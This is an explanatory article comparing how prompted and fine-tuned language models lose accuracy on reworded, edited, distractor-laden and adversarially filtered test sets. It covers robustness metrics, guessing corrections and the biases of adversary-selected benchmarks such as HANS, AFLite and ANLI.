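# How prompted and supervised language models hold up on altered and adversarial question sets

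## Prompted models, supervised models and altered test sets

A language model is a neural network that predicts text using its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. It gets most of its general ability from pre-training, a first stage in which it continues, or fills gaps in, huge amounts of ordinary writing. People can then use the model for a particular task, such as answering questions about a passage, in two ways. If they describe the task in the input text, called the prompt, and leave the weights unchanged, it is a *prompted model* for that task. If they train it further on labelled examples, usually thousands of questions with their correct answers, it becomes a *supervised model*, which much of the literature calls a fine-tuned model.

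Researchers score both kinds of model on a test set, a list of questions with known answers that they hold back from training. A supervised model's test questions normally come from the same collection as its training questions, so the two have similar subjects and wording. A high score therefore doesn't show how well the model would answer questions that are worded differently or that ask about another kind of text. To find out, researchers change the test questions and run the model again. The unaltered questions are the *original set*, and the deliberately changed versions are the *perturbed set*.

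In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave a reason to expect prompted and supervised models to behave differently on altered test sets. A large model trained on a narrow set of examples can learn accidental patterns peculiar to that set, and a model that only receives a prompt has less opportunity to do so. They did not fine-tune GPT-3, so this remained an expectation. Most later direct comparisons date from 2022 and 2023.

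### One question, four routes

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) uses an example about American football that can illustrate all the methods. According to the passage, Peyton Manning became the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl at 39, breaking the record of John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. It comes from SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a stretch of text from the paragraph.

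**An added output layer.** Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, took a pre-trained model of 110 million or 340 million weights and added a small new part for each task. Question and passage enter as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token *i* the model computes a vector T_i, which in the smaller version is a list of 768 numbers. The new part consists of two more vectors of that length, S for the start of the answer and E for its end. The probability that the answer starts at token *i* is

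P_i = exp(S·T_i) / Σ_j exp(S·T_j)

and the same formula with E in place of S gives the end. A candidate answer that runs from token *i* to token *j* scores S·T_i + E·T_j, and the model outputs the highest-scoring candidate whose end does not precede its start. If training has gone well, that candidate is "John Elway".

Training goes through the SQuAD examples three times, in batches of 32, and adjusts S, E and every pre-trained weight. In the smaller BERT, S and E add only 1,536 numbers, but training also changes the other 110 million. The finished model can only mark a stretch of text, so another task needs another copy. If the task were to choose a label instead, such as whether the passage supports the claim that Elway was 38, a classification layer would replace S and E. This layer holds one vector per label, and the model scores each label by taking the dot product of its vector with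 the vector of a marker token at the start of the sequence. Training would again adjust all the weights together.

**Training to write the answer.** A model can learn from the same labelled examples without any new layer. The passage and question go in as a prompt, the model generates "John Elway" token by token, and training adjusts the existing weights to make those tokens more probable. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, call this prompt fine-tuning. Despite the name, the result is a supervised model. Methods such as adapters and LoRA also produce supervised models, though they train only a small number of existing or added weights and freeze the rest. The term "few-shot" can also mislead, since Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned some GPT-type models on as few as 16 examples, which changed the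 models' weights.

**A prompt with demonstrations.** The prompt begins with demonstrations, which are other passages, each followed by a question and its answer. The Elway passage and question come last, and the model continues the text. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. The demonstrations do not change the model's weights. Brown and colleagues called the process *in-context learning*, but left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from pre-training.

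**A prompt without demonstrations.** In the zero-shot setting, the model gets only an instruction, the passage and the question. Its weights again stay unchanged. This setting is the most convenient but often the hardest, because an instruction alone may not specify what form the answer should take. For example, Brown and colleagues point out that a request for a table of 200-metre world records leaves the columns unspecified. GPT-3 answered the trivia questions in TriviaQA without any reference text, scoring 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit in the prompt. The last score was the best then known for answering without reference text, even when compared with supervised models.

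### How researchers alter a test set

The mildest change is to reword the question without changing the answer. The football question might become "Who was the 38-year-old quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII?" A model that now gives a different name is too sensitive to phrasing. Rewordings that preserve the meaning are hard to write, so Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) paid human annotators to write them for *ROBUT*, a benchmark of questions about tables.

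A minimal edit changes the correct answer while altering as little of the text as possible. For example, in a sentence about an astronaut's career, changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts write such edits by hand for ten datasets, which took roughly one person-week per thousand questions. Models typically fail on these edits by repeating the old answer. Gardner and colleagues also point out that any altered set can show that a model has missed something but can't show that it has grasped the task, since nobody can write out every possible variation.

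Jia and Liang left the question and answer alone and added an irrelevant sentence to the passage. When they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the Elway passage, a strong model of the time switched its answer to Jeff Dean. To write such sentences, they changed the names and numbers in the question, invented an answer of the same type, combined the two into a statement by rule and had crowdworkers fix the grammar. The harshest grammatical version uses whichever sentence lowers the tested model's score most. It cut the average score of sixteen models, which includes partial credit for overlap with the right answer, from 75.4 to 36.4. Human readers lost only 3.4 points when the added sentence was chosen at random, so the questions remained fair. All sixteen models predate BERT, so these results are not a guide to how present systems perform.

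Models can also be tested on unedited questions from a new source. Awadalla and colleagues adapted models to SQuAD's Wikipedia questions and then tested them on fifteen other collections, drawn from sources including Amazon reviews, New York Times articles, medical papers and school science textbooks. Test data is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same source as the training data and *out-of-distribution* if it comes from elsewhere. These terms fit zero-shot models only loosely, since such models were not trained for the task on either source, but Awadalla and colleagues keep SQuAD as the common reference point.

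Finally, a test set can consist of questions that a particular model gets wrong. To build several reading datasets, researchers ran an existing model over the candidate questions and discarded those it answered correctly, which is called *adversarial filtering*. The *adversary model* is the one whose mistakes determine which questions are included. Researchers often combine this selection with another kind of change. The *ROBUT* annotators, for example, saw the answers of TaBERT-small, a supervised table model, as they wrote their rewordings, and had to look for wordings that would change those answers. Gardner and colleagues did not use models when writing their edits because such a procedure can bias a test towards one model's weaknesses, which matters a good deal when the test compares two kinds of model.

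### Shortcuts

These changes can hurt a model with a high original score if it relies on *shortcuts*, surface cues that predict the answer in the training data but not in general. Zhao and colleagues found a clear example in WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, where questions that require counting usually begin with "how many". A model trained on these questions can learn to associate counting with those two words. Supervised models are then likely to go wrong when a question begins with "what is the quantity of" instead, even though its meaning and the table are unchanged.

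An ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut such as treating "how many" as a signal to count, because the same people wrote the training and test questions and the shortcut works on both. Gardner and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a systematic gap in the data. Whole types of questions are missing, and a simple rule that would fail on them does well on the rest. An altered test set adds a few questions of the missing types.

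Brown and colleagues allowed that even a zero-shot prompted model could pick up a false pattern if the pattern was very widespread in its pre-training text. But such a model lacks concentrated exposure to the patterns of a single dataset, unless it was previously trained on that dataset.

### What "prompted" means now

That last condition was easy to state in 2020. GPT-3 was trained on text mostly from the web and, apart from test questions that might have slipped into that text (*contamination*), had not been trained on labelled examples of the tasks. The distinction between prompted and supervised models became less clear a year later. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) introduced FLAN, a prompted model that had also received a great deal of supervised training on a range of existing datasets presented as instructions. The researchers grouped the datasets by type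 of task and left the type they meant to test out of training, so the version of FLAN tested on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) had never been trained on it. Without demonstrations, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

Later models have had more training on labelled material. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a deployed model's weights stay fixed while it generates text, but earlier training on human feedback particularly improves its ability to follow an instruction without examples. Labelled material has also moved into earlier stages of training. Two surveys from October 2025, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, list question-answer pairs and instruction data among the usual data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and the final tuning. For example, *LLM-jp-4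 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model family whose developers mix pre-training text with a large collection of instructions and responses covering dialogue, reasoning, mathematics and code.

Even a "base" model, which its makers release as only pre-trained, may have been trained on the kind of task used to test it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. At equal pre-training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks, and both gaps shrank to about half a point. They explain the original gaps by suggesting that the newer models had already trained on that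 kind of task. This differs from contamination because the test questions themselves need not have appeared in the training data. The evidence is strong but indirect, because the training data of most recent models is not public.

A model is "prompted" on a test if nobody trained it for that test, even if it had supervised training on other tasks. The same model can therefore be prompted on one test and supervised on another. The research model in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) had a mid-training mix of 460,000 conversations, 100,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU's auxiliary training set and 8,000 problems from GSM8K. Because it trained on GSM8K problems, it is a supervised model on GSM8K, even when it is given a problem in a prompt. MMLU is less clear because its auxiliary set comes from other multiple-choice benchmarks, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues explain, so the model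 has trained on the format but not on that exam.

The classic studies compared prompted GPT-3-era models with supervised BERT-era models, at a time when the two kinds were easier to tell apart. In *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 eight or sixteen demonstrations and compared it with supervised BERT and RoBERTa models of 123 million to 354 million weights. Zhao and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 two demonstrations and compared it with supervised table models built on BERT and on BART, which is also from that generation. The models in these comparisons differ in far more than whether they were trained for the task. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about 500 times as many as the larger BERT, and was trained on different text. Awadalla and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the method, because they ran some of the same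 GPT-type models both with a bare prompt and after fine-tuning.

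## How a loss of accuracy is scored

Comparing a prompted model with a supervised one produces at least four accuracies, because each model is tested on both the original and the altered questions. Researchers turn these accuracies into a robustness score in several ways, and the choice of method can change which model scores as more robust. This happens in one result from Si and colleagues, who gave a prompted GPT-3 and two supervised models the same pair of tests.

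### From MNLI to HANS

The supervised models had trained on MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* to test whether a model can tell what follows from a sentence. Each pair is labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second (if the first is true, so is the second), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

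When every word of the second sentence in an MNLI pair also appears in the first, a model can usually get the label right by answering "entailment". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and 261 that break it. They built a test, HANS, in which the rule is right only half the time. For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".

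HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule. In some pairs, the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, as with "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced". In others, it is a complete grammatical unit of the first, as with "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept". For each of the three versions, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates that fit the rule and five that break it, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in total. They used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart in these sentences. They count a model's answer of "contradiction" or "neutral" as non-entailment.

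Si and colleagues put 16 MNLI demonstrations in GPT-3's prompt and none from HANS. The first three rows below are their figures. The other rows are calculated from those figures and do not appear in their paper.

| | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNLI (%) | 86.2 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| Accuracy on HANS (%) | 71.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| Drop (points) | 14.8 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| Relative drop (%) | 17.2 | 13.5 | 3.0 |
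| MNLI, corrected for guessing | 79.3 | 83.6 | 66.4 |
| HANS, corrected for guessing | 42.8 | 54.2 | 50.6 |
| Drop, corrected for guessing | 36.5 | 29.4 | 15.8 |

### Drop, relative drop and plain accuracy

If A_o is a model's accuracy on the original set and A_p its accuracy on the perturbed set, then

drop = A_o − A_p

relative drop = (A_o − A_p) / A_o

HANS is not a perturbed set in the strict sense, since McCoy and colleagues wrote new sentences instead of editing MNLI's, but the formulas work the same way. By either one GPT-3 is far ahead, and Si and colleagues concluded that prompting it was more robust than fine-tuning the smaller models. Yet RoBERTa answered more of the HANS pairs correctly. Anyone choosing between the two for sentences of that kind would, on these figures, do slightly better with the model that had the larger drop. (GPT-3 did beat BERT on HANS.)

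The drop in accuracy measures how consistent a model is across two tests, and a model can be consistent because its accuracy was low from the start. GPT-3 started 11.5 points behind RoBERTa on MNLI, so its accuracy had less room to fall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary models, one that falls from 80% to 75% and one that falls from 90% to 76%. They would call the first more robust, even though it is less accurate on the second test.

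Accuracy on the perturbed set rises whenever a model gets better at the task in general, so it can't distinguish a model that resists the alteration from one that is stronger overall. That is a good reason to publish accuracy on both the original and perturbed sets, not only the difference between them.

### Correcting for guessing

A relative drop treats zero as the worst possible score, but on a multiple-choice test a model can get a fair number right by guessing. Suppose a model falls from 60% to 50% on a test with two equally common answers. Its relative drop is only 17%, although it has lost everything it had over a coin toss. If c is the accuracy expected from guessing, the formula

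corrected accuracy = (A − c) / (1 − c)

puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1, or 100 when multiplied up.

Correcting for guessing matters for MNLI and HANS because a guesser gets about a third of MNLI right and half of HANS. After the correction, RoBERTa falls about 29 points from MNLI to HANS and GPT-3 falls about 16. RoBERTa's drop is less than twice GPT-3's, compared with five times before the correction. Much of GPT-3's apparent stability came from HANS being easier to guess.

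This correction doesn't remove another effect of merging the labels. Confusing "neutral" with "contradiction" lowers a model's accuracy on MNLI but not on HANS. If half of each model's MNLI errors were of this kind, scoring MNLI with two labels would raise GPT-3 to 88.8% and RoBERTa to about 94.5%. GPT-3's drop would then be roughly 13.5 points instead of 2.3, and RoBERTa's would be roughly 17.5. The true share of such errors could be higher or lower.

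Floor effects are the extreme case. A model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose, so its drop will be small. Si and colleagues also tested text-curie-001, a much smaller GPT-3 model, on QQP, where the task is to say whether two questions mean the same, and on PAWS, a harder test of the same skill. It scored 40.1% and 32.1%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its drop of 8.0 points was still smaller than the 9.8-point drop of code-davinci-002, which scored 83.5% and 73.7% with the same number of demonstrations.

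An average near the guessing level can also hide a consistent bias. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 50% on HANS, the same as random guessing, because it is right on every pair that fits the shortcut and wrong on every pair that breaks it. The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested in 2019 came close to this pattern, with nearly perfect scores on the pairs that fit and mostly under 10% on those that don't. GPT-3 showed a weaker form of it. On non-entailments, GPT-3 scored 96.9% where the second sentence only reused words from the first, but 53.7% where that sentence was an unbroken run of words from the first and 42.2% where it was a complete grammatical unit of the first. On entailments of the same three types, it scored between 84% and 88%. Neither the overall 75.3% nor the 2.3-point drop shows these differences.

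### Retained accuracy

A drop is also a net figure. When a perturbed set contains an altered version of each original question, researchers can follow every question through the change. Let *a* be the number a model gets right both times, *b* the number it gets right and then wrong, and *c* the number it gets wrong and then right. With *n* questions in total,

drop = (b − c) / n

retained accuracy = a / (a + b)

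Zhao and colleagues call retained accuracy on their table questions "Robustness Accuracy". When they added columns to the tables, the accuracy of TAPAS, a supervised model, fell only from 48.9% to 47.1%, but its retained accuracy was 89.3%. These figures imply that about 5.2 of every 100 questions went from right to wrong and about 3.4 from wrong to right.

Retained accuracy leaves out every question that the model originally got wrong. A weak model may therefore be tested only on easy questions, while a strong one must also keep its correct answers to hard ones. This could favour GPT-3 in the table study, where it started at 42.9% accuracy and the best supervised model started at 61.0%. Comparing the two only on questions that both got right before the change would remove much of the problem. No such calculation is possible for MNLI and HANS, because no HANS pair is an altered MNLI pair.

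### Chance variation

With paired questions, a drop can be measured more precisely than two separate scores would suggest. Its standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from having tested only *n* questions, is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 90% to 85%, with 70 answers going from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the standard error of the 5-point drop is 0.94 points. It would be about 1.47 points if the two accuracies came from unrelated sets of 1,000 questions each. Pairing the questions reduces the standard error because those that a model gets right both times, or wrong both times, add no noise to the difference. To compare two models' drops on the same questions, one can subtract one model's change on each question from the other's and take the standard error of the mean difference.

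These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but the HANS pairs are not. If they were independent, a score of 75.3% on all 30,000 pairs would have a standard error of a quarter of a point, and RoBERTa's lead of 1.8 points would be unlikely to be due to chance. But the pairs come from 30 templates, and results differ sharply between templates. McCoy and colleagues' BERT model scored 39% on one type of non-entailment that reused the first sentence's words and 0% on another. With different templates, GPT-3 might well have scored higher than RoBERTa.

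Prompted models can add noise too. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-3 at a temperature of 0.7, where the model chooses each next token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. This lowers retained accuracy even when the questions are unaltered. Suppose a model always answers 30% of the questions correctly, answers another 20% correctly half the time, and never gets the rest. Its accuracy averages 40%. If it takes the identical test twice, it will be right both times on an average of 35% of the questions, which gives a retained accuracy of about 87.5% even though the expected drop in accuracy is zero.

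Random sampling can change a prompted model's answer even when the question stays the same, which makes the model look less stable than it is. A supervised model that always outputs its highest-scoring answer doesn't have this noise. Asking the original questions twice would show how much of the loss comes from sampling. Small samples also add uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 200 examples of each change, and it had originally answered about 82 of them correctly, so a retained accuracy of 94% has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

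### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on the original test are usually more accurate on the new one too. Taori and colleagues therefore asked whether a model does better on the new test than its original accuracy would predict. For 78 standard image classifiers, they plotted accuracy on other photographs against accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted a line through the points. A model's *effective robustness* is its height above that line.

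The relationship is close to a straight line once both axes use the logit scale,

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

which stretches out the scores near 0% and 100%. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is as large a step as going from 50% to 68%. If x is in-distribution accuracy, the out-of-distribution accuracy that the line predicts is

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where expit reverses the logit, and *w* and *b* are the slope and intercept of the line. Effective robustness is then

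ρ = A_out − β(A_in)

where A_in and A_out are the model's actual accuracies on the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets.

The MNLI figures can illustrate the calculation, though two supervised models are far too few to establish a trend. On logit-transformed accuracies, a line through BERT and RoBERTa has a slope of about 1.11 and an intercept of about −1.12. It predicts 56% on HANS for a model with GPT-3's 77.6% on MNLI. GPT-3 scored 75.3% on HANS, so its effective robustness would be about 19 points. GPT-3's result looks much more impressive by this measure than by the plain drop, because it is compared with a hypothetical supervised model that is equally weak on MNLI rather than with a model that loses no accuracy.

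Awadalla and colleagues applied the method to question answering with over 350 models. They plotted each model's average score on their fifteen other collections against its SQuAD score. They fitted the line to the fully fine-tuned models, so those models have an effective robustness of about zero as a group. The zero-shot and in-context models lay above the line.

A high value is not always good news. Taori and colleagues found that image models trained to withstand tiny, deliberately harmful changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test using neighbouring video frames. But among models of one common design, ResNet-50, such special training lowered accuracy on that test by 8.5 points on average. The models were above the line because their ordinary accuracy had fallen even further. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report the change in accuracy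 on the new test that a training method causes, which they call relative robustness. (It is unrelated to the relative drop.)

Effective robustness can also fall without any loss of accuracy. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained BERT models of several sizes to recognise positive and negative opinions in single sentences, then tested them on whole paragraphs. The larger models did better on the sentences but no better on the paragraphs, so their effective robustness was lower.

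The method also needs a line that fits, because a model's distance from its predicted score means little when accuracy on the original test is a poor predictor. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 model had misclassified, the trend bends sharply. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, and that scores climbed steeply for stronger ones. For language, *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reports that in-distribution accuracy predicts performance on adversarial questions less well for models fine-tuned on a few prompted examples than for fully supervised ones.

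### Which test is in-distribution for a prompted model?

Putting SQuAD on the horizontal axis makes sense for models fine-tuned on it, but it is only a convention for zero-shot models, because their pre-training text may resemble several of the tests or none.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed with image models that the choice of which accuracy to put on the horizontal axis can reverse the result. Earlier work, including *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), had put ImageNet accuracy there and found high effective robustness for CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures and can then classify photographs without labelled examples. Shi and colleagues trained some models on ImageNet and some CLIP models on YFCC,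 a collection of captioned pictures, and tested them all on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs gathered in the same way as ImageNet's. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models when ImageNet accuracy was on the horizontal axis, but mostly below them when YFCC accuracy was used instead.

The explanation is simple. A model tends to score lower on a test that doesn't match its training data. The line then predicts a low score on the new test too, and the model beats the prediction. Shi and colleagues therefore used two in-distribution tests, one for each training set, and fitted a plane instead of a line:

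β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

where x and y are accuracies on the two tests. The average effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For CLIP models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, it fell from 5.96 points to zero. The plane also predicted much better. On one set of artistic renderings of objects, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in a group of 107 ImageNet and LAION models, and the two accuracies together explained 98%. Some of the models that Shi and colleagues downloaded ready-made, which played no part in the fitting, did stay several points above the plane on individual tests.

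The same thing could lift prompted language models above the line in the SQuAD plot. For example, a model that has never trained on SQuAD may miss its conventions about answer length and so get a low SQuAD score for reasons that matter less on other tests. Shi and colleagues did not test this because they worked only with images and left language to later research. Their remedy would also be hard to apply to GPT-3 and similar models because it requires knowing everything each model trained on. It also assumes that the in-distribution tests resemble one another more than they resemble the new ones. They acknowledge that with web-scale training data, the "new" tests may not be new to the model.

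Even if the objection is right, prompted models did better on other question sets than supervised models with the same SQuAD scores. That is useful to anyone who has only a SQuAD score to judge a model by. It is much weaker evidence that prompting itself made the models robust, because a poor match between prompted models and SQuAD could produce the same plot.

Effective robustness also depends on the choice of baseline models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on training sets of many sizes and interpolated between the results to compare methods at equal in-distribution accuracy. On sentence-pair inference and opinion classification, zero-shot models were on or below the trend for models fine-tuned with a prompt, even though the zero-shot models had seen no in-distribution examples. The models fine-tuned with a prompt were above the trend for ordinary fine-tuning only when training data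 was scarce, and their advantage had disappeared by about 1,000 examples for inference and about 130 for opinion classification. A zero-shot model could therefore have positive effective robustness against a line fitted to ordinary fine-tuned models but none against a line fitted to models fine-tuned on a few dozen prompted examples.

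## Test sets built against one kind of model

A test set made of an adversary model's mistakes is biased against that model and its close relatives, so comparing them on it with a model of another kind is unfair. The drop, the relative drop and effective robustness have the same bias, because all three are calculated from accuracy on the selected questions.

### How selection separates equal models

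Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 100 questions. Each misses 20, including 10 that both miss, so both score 80%. A researcher then keeps only the 20 questions that A missed. A scores 0% on them, and B, which missed 10 of them, scores 50%. A's score has dropped by 80 points and B's by 30, although the models and the wording of the questions are the same.

Researchers often select questions with one copy of a model and run the final test on another copy. If someone trains A again with the examples in a different order, the new copy might also miss 20 questions, including 15 that the old copy missed. It would then score 25% on the selected set, still half of B's score.

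Let E_A be the set of questions that A misses, E_M the set that some other model M misses, and |E| the number of questions in a set. On the questions A missed,

accuracy of M = 1 − |E_A ∩ E_M| / |E_A|

where E_A ∩ E_M contains the questions that both models miss. M's score therefore depends entirely on how many of A's errors it repeats. If the two models' errors were unrelated, B would miss about 4 of A's 20 questions, in line with its ordinary error rate, and would still score 80%. It scores 50% because it shares 10 errors instead of 4. Some sharing is normal, since certain questions are hard for every model. The unfair part is the additional sharing between models that have the same pre-trained weights or learned the same shortcuts from the same training examples. A prompted model never trained on those examples, so it might repeat fewer of a supervised adversary's errors.

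Selection doesn't have to favour either model. If the researcher keeps every question that A or B missed, 30 questions remain and each model gets 10 of them right, or 33%. Where U is the number of questions kept,

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = (|E_B| − |E_A|) / U

This rule discards only questions that both models answered correctly, which don't affect the difference between them. The better model stays ahead, and its lead grows by a factor of 100/30 in this example. Keeping only the 10 questions that both models missed would make comparison impossible, because both would score zero. The rule also treats models evenly only if they took part in the selection. A third model with 20 misses, 15 of them among the 30 questions, would score 50% despite being no better than A or B.

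Selection also raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose four of the 100 questions have a wrong official answer and A answers all four correctly. A's answers are marked as misses, so all four questions enter the set selected against A. They make up 4% of the full set but 20% of the selected one.

### Filtering with AFLite

*WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a large set of commonsense puzzles, also introduced an automatic way to select hard questions called AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, worked out the theory behind it and tested it on other datasets. The aim is to remove questions that a model can answer through shortcuts, including shortcuts that no human would notice. The procedure is as follows:

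1. Fine-tune the adversary model on a small part of the dataset and set that part aside. For the WinoGrande puzzles, this meant tuning RoBERTa on 6,000 of 53,000 questions.
2. Run the tuned model over the remaining questions and save the vector it computes for each one just before its output layer.
3. Pick some of these questions at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict their answers from their vectors. Use it to answer the questions that were not picked. Repeat this with many random splits.
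4. Give each question a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions made for it divided by the total number of predictions made for it.
5. Remove the questions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, provided that their scores reach a threshold such as 0.75.
6. Go back to step 3 with the remaining questions. Stop when too few questions reach the threshold or when the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

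The classifiers are weak, so they succeed mainly on questions whose answers are easy to predict from the adversary's vectors. The adversary computes those vectors only once. An earlier version of adversarial filtering had to retrain a model in every round, which took a great deal of compute with a model like BERT.

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite with RoBERTa vectors to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. The filter reduced the dataset from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. Model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while human accuracy stayed high.

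They also found good evidence that the filter removes shortcuts. When RoBERTa was trained on the filtered pairs, its accuracy on the HANS non-entailments rose from 28.2% to 46.3% where the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, and from 21.7% to 38.5% where it is a complete grammatical unit. Training on a random sample of the same size gave only 19.6% and 13.8%. We can't tell from the 30-point fall on SNLI how hard the remaining pairs would be for a very different model, because RoBERTa's vectors determined which pairs stayed.

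### Eighteen adversaries

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined how much the choice of adversary matters. They ran AFLite with 18 adversary models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA, BART and DeBERTa. Their four datasets were MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

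The modified procedure filtered only the test questions. The linear classifiers were trained on training questions, and each round dropped every test question that reached the threshold of 0.75. For each of the 18 models, one copy supplied the vectors for filtering, and a separately fine-tuned copy was tested on the remaining questions. The first copy was fine-tuned on a tenth of the MNLI or SNLI training data or on 5,000 commonsense questions, and the second on the full training data. A model tested on questions filtered with its own vectors was thus in the same position as the retrained copy of A. The published results are averages over three fine-tuning runs and three filtering runs.

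Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set, and the strongest adversary, a large DeBERTa model, scored 90.8%. After filtering with that adversary, no model scored above 45%. Under the strongest filters, scores on MNLI and SNLI were mostly between 35% and 45%, where guessing gives about 33%, but most models stayed well above chance on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

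Scores generally fell as the adversaries became stronger, but the weakest models did slightly better on MNLI, SNLI and SocialIQA. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with a weak adversary keeps questions that contradict the simple shortcuts weak models rely on. Strong adversaries answer many of those questions correctly, so the filter removes them.

The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Some of this change is probably noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. A few questions can move a model several places when 18 models score within about ten points of each other. On the two commonsense tests, where scores were more spread out, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order also depended on the adversary.

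When models were tested on questions filtered with their own pre-trained version, nearly all of them fell in the ranking, usually by several places. Only the weakest models, which had no room to fall, kept their place, and no model rose. Noise is a much less convincing explanation here, because random reshuffling should have moved at least a few models up. The formula for shared errors predicts this pattern, which appeared even though the filtering and tested copies had been trained separately.

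AFLite also selected questions on which people disagree. Five annotators had labelled each test pair in MNLI and SNLI, and the majority label became the official answer. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI test set and 88.1% on SNLI's, but 73.2% for both on the pairs that survived the strongest adversary. On the pairs removed in the first round, it was about 91% for MNLI and 90% for SNLI. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the surviving pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In any of these cases, comparing models on the filtered set relies heavily on the pairs whose official answers are least certain.

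Phang and colleagues tested 18 supervised models but did not test GPT-3 or any other prompted model. Their results show a penalty for the supervised model that a test set was built against, but not whether prompted models avoid that penalty.

### Questions written until the model fails

Researchers can ask people to write new questions while a model answers them live, instead of filtering existing ones. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Adversarial NLI* to build ANLI, which has the same three labels as MNLI.

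An online worker received a passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a sentence that fitted the label. The model then predicted a label, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each. If the prediction was wrong, the worker explained what might have caused the mistake and moved on. If it was right, the worker tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. Two other people then checked each sentence that fooled the model, and a third settled any disagreement. The test set contains only sentences that passed this check.

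In one example, the passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage, but the model labelled it an entailment.

The adversary in the first of three rounds was the larger BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. In round 2 it was a group of RoBERTa models that had also trained on the round 1 data and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The system picked one of these models at random for each attempt, to keep workers from just exploiting the quirks of a single model. For round 3, the adversaries also trained on the round 2 data, and the passages came from news, fiction, debates and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia. Workers found the later models harder to fool, with confirmed model errors making up 18.3% of the sentences written in round 1, 8.1%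 in round 2 and 8.6% in round 3.

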